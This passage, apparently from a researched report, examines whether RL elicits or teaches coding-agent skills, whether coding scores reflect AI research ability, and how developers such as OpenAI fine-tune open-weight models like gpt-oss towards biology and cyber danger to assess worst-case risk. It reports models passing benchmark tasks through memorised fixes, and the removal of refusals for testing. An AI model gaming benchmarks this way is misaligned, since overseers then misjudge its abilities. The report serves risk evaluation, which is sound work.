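Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code with RL, without a teacher, and examined how it had failed before training. On the DeepSWE benchmark, 83 of the original model's 113 runs failed. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the failed runs broke none of the existing tests. In most cases, the model had built a large part of the feature but missed something.

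The team compared runs by the original and trained models on the same tasks, concentrating on tasks that only the trained model solved. They found four recurring faults in the original model's runs:

- It lost a requirement between reading the specification and finishing the code.
- It tested only the cases that its own code already handled. In one task, default parameter values had to work in both named and anonymous functions. The model supported only the anonymous form and wrote all its tests for that form.
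- It broke something that the task required it to preserve. Asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, it deleted two components and judged the deletion harmless.
- It checked its work against an unverified assumption. It treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then compared its solver with reference data that rested on the same assumption.

A task involving FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, shows the first fault. The eighteenth of the specification's 20 requirements was a component that tracks requests, with the methods `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The original model wrote working code for both but defined them as separate functions instead of as methods of the component. It passed 121 of the feature's 137 tests and failed the other 16 because they called the methods on the component. The trained model put the methods on the component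 and passed all 137 tests.

The trained model's solution to the physics problem is stronger evidence of existing knowledge. The model chose a two-dimensional function as the answer, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair to check the solver. Numerical analysts call this the method of manufactured solutions. The training set contained no tasks about solvers for such equations, so the model must have learned the technique before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have taught it to look for an independent check, but not how to construct this one.

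Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mostly had the knowledge it needed and learned a way of finishing work. The evidence fits this, but they selected the cases from tasks where training had helped and gave each model only one attempt per task. One attempt doesn't show whether the original model would have put the FastAPI methods in the right place one time in five or made the same mistake a hundred times in a row. In the first case training made the model more reliable, while in the second it gave the model something that repeated attempts could not.

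### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

Yue and colleagues argue that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach but does not add new ones. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

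An invented example shows how the order can reverse. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model scores almost three times as high in a single attempt, but it can no longer solve one of the two problems. Yue and colleagues observed something similar during a training run. The single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

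Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the untrained models' success. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The untrained model had answered 25 of them correctly, with at least one sound derivation for 24 of those. Zhang and colleagues cite another result that favours elicitation, in which random rewards improved some models' mathematics scores. Such rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they cannot have taught the models any.

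Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It solved more problems than the base model, however many attempts both were allowed. They argue that imitation can teach a model new abilities, while RL mainly elicits those it already has. But their programming tests used standalone problems, and they suggest that RL might add more if a model could interact with an environment over many turns, as a coding agent does.

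Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter agent that searches a small set of documents. Some questions need two dependent searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding that director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the agent solved 77 before RL and 81 afterwards. The authors take this as evidence that RL extended what the agent could do.

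The evidence is thin. The agent gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training made no difference. Its single-attempt score fell from 36.3% to 33.5%, so this was not a typical case of successful RL. The paper also attributes the gain to a shift towards strategies the agent already used, which is close to Yue and colleagues' position.

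Zhai and colleagues' comparison with imitation is firmer. An agent trained on expert runs for the same 200 questions solved only 73. It missed nine questions that the RL agent solved, and solved one that the RL agent missed. It also tried about 15 distinct search sequences per question, compared with 40 before training. Imitation can evidently widen or narrow a model's range, depending on what the model imitates. Zhai and colleagues constructed their expert runs from the dataset's annotations, whereas Yue and colleagues' student learned from a strong model's full reasoning.

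### Repeated attempts by coding agents

Nobody appears to have run a coding agent hundreds of times per task both before and after RL, so Yue and colleagues' claim remains untested for these agents. Released models do have a wide reach without further training. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best agent at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyses the same runs and finds that the share of unsolved tasks shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts $k$:

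$$1 - \text{pass@}k \propto k^{-0.12}$$

Each doubling of attempts therefore solves about 8% of the tasks still unsolved. A curve of this form that starts at 15.9% reaches about 57% at 250 attempts, close to the measured figure.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Golubev and colleagues, who measured scores with up to ten attempts. In their first RL stage, the single-attempt score rose by 15.2 points and the ten-attempt score by 11.6, so the advantage from training narrowed slightly with more attempts but was far from disappearing. Over all of training, both scores rose by about 27 points.

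If the original model's unsolved share kept shrinking at the rate seen between one and ten attempts, the model would need about 30 attempts to match the trained model's single-attempt score of 39.0%, and about 1,000 to match its ten-attempt score of 58.4%. This rough extrapolation suggests that much of the single-attempt gain could come from greater reliability. The ten-attempt result is harder to explain this way, although the trained model's longer context may have helped.

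*Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports results for a 72-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning by imitation. Before this fine-tuning, the model solved 73.8% of SWE-bench Verified with 30 attempts per task in Agentless, a scaffold with a fixed workflow. After fine-tuning on the public SWE-smith runs, it solved 74.0% with ten attempts per task in the SWE-agent scaffold. It solved about the same share of tasks with a third of the attempts, as one would expect if training mostly made it more efficient. But the scaffold changed along with the weights, and the two sets of solved tasks may differ.

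The training method can also affect the range of tasks a model solves. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) used RL to raise a 72-billion-parameter model from 9.4% to 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, giving the agent guidance during training. The model's lead over one trained without guidance grew with the number of attempts. This suggests that guidance helped the model reach more solutions, and not only repeat the same ones more reliably. Both models had been trained, however, so the comparison does not show how the range of either compares with that of the original model.

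### When the difference matters

An assessor who has to decide what a model's release contributed needs to know whether training elicited the ability or taught it. Someone who only wants a working coding agent has little reason to care, because the agent fixes the same bugs either way.

The Kimi gains look mostly elicited. The weights already contained most of the necessary knowledge, and 1,700 tasks were enough to make the model use it better. Much of the resulting ability therefore came with the release, and an assessor who reported only the original score would have understated what the developer was making available. With SWE-Gym, a larger part of the ability may have come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which anyone could already pay to use. If so, the release of the Qwen weights contributed a model that could learn some of that ability.

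Before a model's release, an assessor can look for unused ability by trying other scaffolds, making many attempts and training on a few good examples. Taught gains are harder to predict because they depend partly on the teachers and data that become available later. In 2024, no test of Qwen2.5-Coder alone could have shown how much it would learn from Qwen3-Coder-480B, which did not yet exist.

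## What higher coding scores say about AI research ability

An assessor concerned about automated AI research needs to know which ability has improved, regardless of whether training elicited or taught it. A model that gains 30 points on SWE-bench Verified has become better at passing that benchmark's tests. Concluding that it has become better at AI research requires four assumptions, each with weaker evidence than the last: that the tests measure bug-fixing, that this skill carries over to other programming, that it also carries over to machine-learning experiments, and that running experiments well is most of what research takes.

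### Unfair tests and memorised answers

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the issue did not describe, and another 5.1% had other faults.

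One faulty task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to show type hints in the class diagrams that pylint draws. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution fails if it uses another name. A SymPy task describes only one of the three bugs that the original pull request fixed, but its tests cover all three.

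The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. Faults of this kind tend to hide a gain from training. Suppose a share $f$ of the tasks is impossible both before and after training. If the measured gain is $\Delta$, the gain on the sound tasks is

$$\Delta_{\text{sound}} = \frac{\Delta}{1-f}$$

With $f = 0.164$, the 33.4 points that SWE-smith added to its 32-billion-parameter model would be about 40 points on the sound tasks.

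Memorisation is more worrying, because it can raise a score without any gain in ability. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these, a Django task, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a GPT-5.2 model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks.

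OpenAI did not test open-weight models in this way, so it is unclear how much the Qwen models had memorised. Fine-tuning on other repositories doesn't add the benchmark's answers, but it could help a model use what it already knew. A model that cannot write a valid command cannot apply a patch it remembers, and training it to operate the scaffold would let it use both real skill and memorised fixes.

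Testing a model on tasks newer than it is can help show whether its gains come from memorised fixes. The agent that Golubev and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5 more than doubled its score on the May and June 2025 batches of SWE-rebench, which postdate the original model. The Kimi model also improved on benchmarks released after its developers had collected their training tasks. Memorised fixes can't explain most of the improvement in those two cases. The SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith models don't appear to have been tested this way.

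OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but retracted that advice because of a second audit, its own *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1% of the public tasks). In a parallel review, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 broken (27.4%).

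Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. A model that solved every sound task and every lenient one, but none of the other broken tasks, would score between 75% and 77%, yet the best frontier model had already reached 80.3%. If the audits are right, models are using good guesses or prior knowledge to pass some tasks that they could not solve from the issue text alone. SWE-Bench Pro scores therefore need the same caution as scores on the older benchmark, especially when the gain is only a few points.

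### From one project to others

An agent can also improve by learning the conventions of a particular codebase. To test this, Yang and colleagues took a version of SymPy from just before January 2022, planted 1,276 bugs in it, and collected 700 successful runs at fixing them. They trained their 32-billion-parameter agent further on these runs, then tested it on the 22 SymPy tasks in SWE-bench Verified dated after the cutoff. Its score rose from 33.3% to 42.4%.

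That difference is two tasks. One third of 22 is not a whole number, so the scores are presumably averages over several runs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on SymPy runs scored 21.2%, while one trained on the same number of runs from 100 repositories scored 13.6%. The specialists scored higher in both comparisons and lost only a little general performance, but 22 tasks are too few to show how large the benefit is.

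Yang and colleagues trained models on 700 runs drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, and the overall benchmark score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories. The added repositories are not in the benchmark, which suggests that the models learned more than facts about individual projects.

The SWE-smith model barely improved in programming languages other than Python. SWE-HERO later did far better in them after training only on Python, so the earlier result was due more to that model and its training than to a general limit on transfer between languages.

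For research, which takes long runs, a bigger concern is that the trained SWE-smith agent fixed bugs efficiently when things went well but often got stuck when they didn't. More than a quarter of its runs contained a stretch of at least ten repeated commands, usually to display another part of a file, compared with fewer than 4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs. The SWE-smith agent's runs with such a stretch failed 89% of the time.

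### Mathematics, science and office work

If training on repositories improved reasoning in general, scores outside programming should rise too. Fu and colleagues report that they do. Their comparison includes HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, SciBench, which has university science questions, and TriviaQA, which tests factual recall:

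| Benchmark | 32B model, before and after | 72B model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 61.4% → 90.5% | 66.8% → 76.3% |
| MATH-500 | 58.0% → 66.2% | 60.4% → 72.6% |
| SciBench | 18.5% → 23.3% | 20.3% → 25.0% |
| TriviaQA | 59.1% → 60.5% | 74.3% → 77.1% |

Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to debugging, which they say trains a model to plan and to break problems into steps. But the "before" scores come from base models, which have learned to continue text and have not been trained to answer questions. Almost any instruction training might teach such a model to reason before it answers and to put the answer where the grading program looks for it.

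After training, the larger model scored 14 points below the smaller one on HumanEval, a set of simple coding exercises, and about as far behind on HumanEval+, a version with stricter tests. Yet it led on all the mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. It is hard to see why the larger model would be worse at writing short functions, so answer format probably affects the scores. Training the same base models on an equal amount of ordinary instruction data would show how much of the gain depends on the software-engineering data. Fu and colleagues did not run that comparison or compare their models with Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions.

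Transfer in the opposite direction, from other work to coding, is in some ways more informative. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work in which their group at Surge AI trained a model on long office tasks that required several tools. The training contained no software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. That would be about 42 more of the 731 public tasks solved.

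The result comes from a company that sells training data, and the benchmark has many broken tasks. But it fits the near-misses in the Kimi study, where the model knew how to program but lost track of requirements. Part of a coding score apparently measures how well a model carries out long instructions of any kind, so a higher score doesn't necessarily reflect better programming. The ability to carry out long instructions could plausibly help with research as well.

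### Training on machine-learning tasks

Few studies have directly tested whether coding gains carry over to AI research by fine-tuning an open-weight model on repository tasks and then measuring it on research tasks. For example, nobody appears to have published RE-Bench results for the SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym or SWE-smith models. RE-Bench is a set of seven research-engineering problems that human experts have also attempted. Most of the evidence comes from models that were also trained on machine-learning tasks and then tested on MLE-bench.

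MLE-bench consists of old contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction model. The agent gets the data and a description, writes and trains its own model, and submits predictions, which a program compares with hidden answers. The agent earns a medal if its score would have earned one on the human leaderboard. The easier Lite version has 22 contests.

In October 2026, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, reported training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, in three stages:

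| After this stage | Contests with a medal | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9% | |
| Imitation of general coding and tool-use runs | 47.0% | 9.1 points |
| Imitation of machine-learning and science runs | 62.1% | 15.1 points |
| RL on machine-learning tasks | 72.7% | 10.6 points |

The first stage, which trained the model on coding, comes closest to a direct test of whether coding training improves AI research ability, and it added two contests out of 22. Changing the scaffold can add half as much. The original model scored 42.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, without any fine-tuning. About three quarters of the total gain came after the model had trained on machine-learning work. That split may understate the coding stage's contribution, because the team did not try the later stages without it, and the later training may have relied on skills learned in the first.

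The second stage used 636 runs by two stronger open-weight teacher models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max. About two thirds of the runs were attempts at Kaggle-style contests, and the rest dealt with experiments from published scientific papers. Du and colleagues removed training tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks. They also cut a run off near its best point if the teacher had found a good solution and then made it worse, so the student would not learn to imitate the decline.

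Reinforcement learning is awkward in this setting because one experiment can take hours. Du and colleagues therefore rewarded the model after each experiment instead of at the end of the run. Everything the model wrote since the previous result shares one reward:

- −1.0 if the model's own error crashed the experiment
- −0.6 if there was no crash but nothing to score
- −0.4 for a valid submission without a medal
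- 1.0 for bronze or silver
- 2.0 for gold

A submission earns an extra 0.2 if it improves on the previous valid one and loses 0.2 if it does worse. For example, if the first attempt is valid but wins no medal, the second improves without reaching bronze, and the third wins silver, the rewards are −0.4, −0.2 and 1.2. When the team instead used GRPO with one reward for the whole run, the score fell from 62.1% to 56.1%.

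The improvement extended beyond the scaffold used in training. In Claude Code, the trained model won medals in 69.7% of contests. On ten tasks from NatureBench, where an agent tries to match or beat results from scientific papers, it clearly beat the published result on five, while the original model beat none. Du and colleagues also had both models improve a scaffold for solving competition mathematics problems with GPT-4.1-nano, a small closed model. On problems from other years, GPT-4.1-nano solved 20.0% with the starting scaffold, 23.3% with the original model's version, and 43.7% with the trained model's version. The trained model's scaffold used more calls per problem, 8.4 instead of 5.7, so some of the difference comes from extra computation.

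Designing a better scaffold is a small piece of AI research, and none of the listed training tasks was of this kind, so the result is stronger evidence of research ability than any SWE-bench score in this field. However, all of these tasks give the agent a metric to improve.

A second team, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sped up RL by shrinking the data. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, they used language models to generate 848 contests with only 50 to 200 examples each, which cut the average time to run a solution from 196 seconds to 14. The reward again gave partial credit. For instance, a run in the right format that produced a valid submission and beat the median threshold earned 0.5 out of 1.

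After RL on these small contests, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won medals in 5 of the 22 real ones, up from 3. The 14-billion-parameter model went from 4 to 5, and the 30-billion-parameter model from 3 to 6. In AIDE, a scaffold that searches through many versions of a solution, the 30-billion-parameter model won 3 medals both before and after training. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model won 6 in AIDE, as many as the best trained model won in the scaffold used for training. Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on 62 contests from another collection, where the trained models did at least slightly better than the originals in both scaffolds.

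Earlier projects showed that even small models can learn such work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with RL beat much larger prompted models on 8 of 12 MLE-bench tasks. The project selected tasks on which the small model could already produce a valid solution at least once in 128 tries, then trained it on those same tasks. The result shows how much a model can improve by practising a known problem, but shows little about how it would perform on new ones. *ML-Agent* (2025) did test a 7-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar tasks, where its average gain was 15.9%, compared with 18.0% on the tasks it had trained on.

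Coding tasks are a poor substitute for machine-learning tasks when an assessor wants to find out how far someone could raise a model's research engineering ability. In the MLExpert results, an assessor who stopped after the general coding stage would have missed most of the achievable improvement.

### Completed experiments and rejected papers

A contest supplies the question, the data and the measure of success, but choosing these is the hard part of much AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on that part using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The agents received only the research question, and the researchers who wrote each paper later graded the agents' work like a conference submission.

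One question was about the personas of language models and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the expected input. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, and had six days, graphics processors, full internet access and $3,000 for model calls.

The agents handled the engineering without human help, except for one scaffold bug that the team had to fix. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and produced complete papers. This surprised the study's collaborators. Nine of the eleven surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

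Both papers were still clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 and the other a 1. The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could, which the paper's reviewer called "a huge leap".

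It isn't clear that more effort would have helped, since both agents spent less than half of their budget for model calls. They also had access to AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped heavily with those of the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although addressing the criticism required a different experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the questions in OpenAI's own scaffold, had nearly all the same problems.

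These systems were much stronger than the fine-tuned models in this field, and their engineering was good enough, so better engineering alone probably would not have fixed the papers. This is the best available evidence against treating a coding score as a measure of overall research ability.

The study is small, and its two papers cannot represent AI research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of them are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

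Training may eventually improve research judgement too, but reinforcement learning would need an automatic grader for research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might serve as one, since they consistently rejected the bad drafts. However, the sample contained no good papers, so it is unclear whether the reviewers can recognise quality or would reject everything.

Agents that can only do engineering could speed up AI progress considerably if most of it comes from improving measurable quantities such as training speed or benchmark scores. Fine-tuning on machine-learning tasks already makes small open-weight models much better at this kind of work. These gains matter much less if progress depends more on choosing questions and abandoning bad ideas. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how frontier development divides between these two kinds of work.

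## How assessments of released models allow for later fine-tuning

An assessor has to judge an open-weight model before its release, but someone else may train it further months later and make it more capable. The assessor can do some of that training in advance and test the result, add a safety margin to the original model's score, or plan to test again when methods improve. OpenAI took the first approach with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025, and published an account of the work.

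### Training gpt-oss towards danger

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the developer trains a copy of the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, tests that copy and never releases it. The OpenAI team applied this method to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

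OpenAI imagined an adversary with technical skill, good reinforcement-learning software, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It simulated this adversary using the software it uses to train its own reasoning models. Outside groups have so far spent far less on coding agents, about $2,000 for SERA and perhaps $23,000 for DeepSWE-Preview.

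OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of risk and sets a "High" level for abilities that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The team trained the model for two of the three:

| Category | Further training | Main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | RL with a web browser and specialist data | Four internal benchmarks, four from the non-profit SecureBio | Below o3 on three of the four internal benchmarks |
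| Cybersecurity | RL in a command-line environment on 264 security challenges | Professional-level challenges, five simulated networks | Below o3 on the challenges; every model scored 0% on the networks without hints |
| AI self-improvement | None | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's own pull requests, PaperBench | No improvement over o3 and o4-mini |

For biology, the model learned to search the web while reasoning about a question. The training data combined public question sets, internal sets that OpenAI built with specialists, and laboratory protocols with errors that o3 had inserted for the model to find. The team also made sure the test version did not refuse questions, because a refusal would count as a lack of ability.

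The trained model beat o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model in the comparison, by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge. It scored lower than o3 on the other three internal benchmarks. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols. It improved on the released model partly because it answered questions that the released model refuses, and partly because it was more capable.

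The cybersecurity training closely resembled training on repositories. In each challenge, the agent must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or decoding a message, and a script can check the answer. The agent worked in a container with security tools and a browser, and the team blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of the training set and counted each as solved if the agent succeeded in any of 12 attempts.

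The score on those challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. It ended three percentage points below o3's, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate successful runs by an internal precursor of o3, and a scaffold in which the model proposed several next steps and chose one. None of these additions raised the score by more than four points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

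OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained gpt-oss did not reach High in either category. This conclusion rests largely on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High and which mostly outscored the trained model.

### How far the two results can be trusted

The biology result is more informative because the training clearly worked. In cybersecurity, the lack of a gain could mean that the model had little untapped capability or that the training was too weak to elicit it. A technical fault is less likely, since the same software had improved the biology scores. But the cybersecurity training set was small, with 264 challenges, whereas Mehta and colleagues used 1,700 tasks to improve Kimi K2.7 Code and Together AI used 4,500 for DeepSWE-Preview.

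Wallace and colleagues also found that most of the security agent's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, wrote tool calls that the scaffold could not parse, and abandoned promising approaches. The team was not surprised that security training did not fix these faults, since the model had already been trained extensively as an agent. The Kimi study gives some reason to think such training leaves room for improvement, since a short period of RL improved a model that was already a strong agent. OpenAI did not test whether training on ordinary software tasks would have helped its security agent.

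The comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models has a different weakness. The team did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, so it underestimated what they could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it is, which strengthens the finding that its release added little danger. It does not affect how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only slightly to the one before.

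### The review by METR

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the final experiments. The reviewers saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from applying the same method to o4-mini, a closed model. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Of the 17, seven were about elicitation, six about additional tests, three about further information and one about a mitigation.

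Much of the advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so METR thought the ProtocolQA result might determine whether a model counted as High. METR asked for training data that resembled the test more closely, and OpenAI added protocols with inserted errors. METR also asked for results with more computation at test time, refusal rates before and after training, and a clear statement of the assumed adversary's resources.

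OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. The ninth may be an urgent request for clear criteria for the High level, which METR considered only partly addressed. When METR raised it again, OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the trained gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from High.

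OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and acted on 11. One recommendation it declined was to choose the best of several attempts in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in some of the tests and expected little benefit from doing it in all of them.

METR's review was only partly independent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

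METR notes in a footnote that OpenAI did not ask it to consider an actor with more resources than the assumed adversary. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which others train further. Each party in such a chain could stay within a modest budget and mean no harm. Coding groups can already build on each other's work in a similar way, for instance by starting from SWE-HERO's published runs.

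### No training for AI self-improvement

The experiments left out self-improvement, the category most directly relevant to software-engineering training. Wallace and colleagues excluded it because they considered the model far from the High level in this category and thought a limited amount of further training was unlikely to substantially raise the agentic abilities involved.

OpenAI therefore tested only the ordinary gpt-oss models in this category. They performed similarly to o3 and o4-mini on 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and came within two points of o4-mini on a set of pull requests from OpenAI's own repositories. The third test used ten papers from PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces published AI research from scratch. OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini were still its highest-scoring models across these tests.

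The first reason may well be right. An agent can do much better on repair tasks and still be far from automating research, as the rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest. The second reason was a prediction that OpenAI could have tested. By August 2025, tens of thousands of repository tasks were public, and the developers of DeepSWE-Preview had already used some of them for RL. A developer with OpenAI's resources could have collected data more easily for this category than for biology.

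The gains in the Kimi study and in MLExpert have since made the prediction look weaker for models in general. Neither study used gpt-oss, so the untapped ability of gpt-oss in this category is unknown. A better test would have been to train gpt-oss on both repository and machine-learning tasks and then run PaperBench again.

### Practice among other developers

Independent bodies have recommended this kind of test more often than developers have reported doing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case evaluation with adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". The institute treats it as part of a full-access audit, in which the auditor can modify the model as well as query it. It ranks two techniques as most important: these audits, to measure the risk, and removing harmful material from the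 training data, to reduce it.

Casper and colleagues searched the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025 for tests that used adversarial fine-tuning before release. Only the gpt-oss report included any. The reports for the other nine families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5, had none, though the team notes that developers may have run tests without reporting them. To the team's knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results from such tests.

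That survey covered releases up to October 2025, so it does not show what the developers of Kimi K2.7 Code and other 2026 models have done. The Kimi study measured part of that model's elicitation gap, but outsiders conducted the study only after the release.

Developers already reported little about their safety evaluations before gpt-oss. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen2 described a brief check for harmful answers, while DeepSeek-V3's described no safety evaluation. Independent evaluators mostly tested finished products through the developers' online services. For its weapons tests, Anthropic used a version of Claude that refused less often, but it did not say how often that version still refused.

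Testing a model that refuses less is only a partial substitute for testing one trained in the relevant field. It shows what the model does when it doesn't refuse, but the model may still lack habits it would learn from a week of training. For coding agents, the gains come from training on the task itself. Removing refusals would change almost nothing, because models rarely refuse to fix a bug.

The essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, makes this case for closed models as well. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and it was unclear from public documents whether it was keeping that commitment. In the comments, a reader recalled that a team planning such evaluations in 2022 had expected fine-tuning to be included eventually, but it was still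 not the norm nearly three years later.

Developers can choose so freely because they share no standard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can publish, after very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It gives the example of Meta, which had a safety framework but released open-weight models without publishing an assessment against it.

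### The European rules

The European Union has the most detailed official guidance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. The code is voluntary, and developers can instead show in another way that they comply with the Act.

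The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2, which covers elicitation. Developers who sign must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise underestimation of a model's capabilities. The methods must match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include scaffolds, tools, more test-time computation and fine-tuning.

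Matching likely misusers is a demanding standard for open-weight models because anyone can train them. On a strict reading, a developer could not assess such a model only as released if likely misusers could afford to train it. But fine-tuning is given as an example of a suitable measure, so a developer could argue that prompts and scaffolds were enough in a particular case.

Under the code, developers must also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, run lighter tests at chosen trigger points and monitor the model after release. The trigger points can depend on time, the amount of computing power or what users are able to do with the model. Developers must review their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if a model has gained, or is likely to gain, materially different capabilities. A new public training set that sharply raises the scores of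 similar models could reasonably count as a reason for an earlier review.

A developer can learn from a new assessment that the risk has grown, but cannot take back copies of an open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor a model after an open-weight release, and that it puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model.

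People who fine-tune a released model usually have few duties of their own. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider under the AI Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts the threshold at a minimum of a third of $10^{25}$ operations. Anyone who exceeds that threshold takes on all the duties that apply to such models.

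The training runs in this field fall far below the line. DeepSWE-Preview took 9,216 processor hours. If each H100 had run at its peak of about $10^{15}$ operations per second the whole time, the total would be

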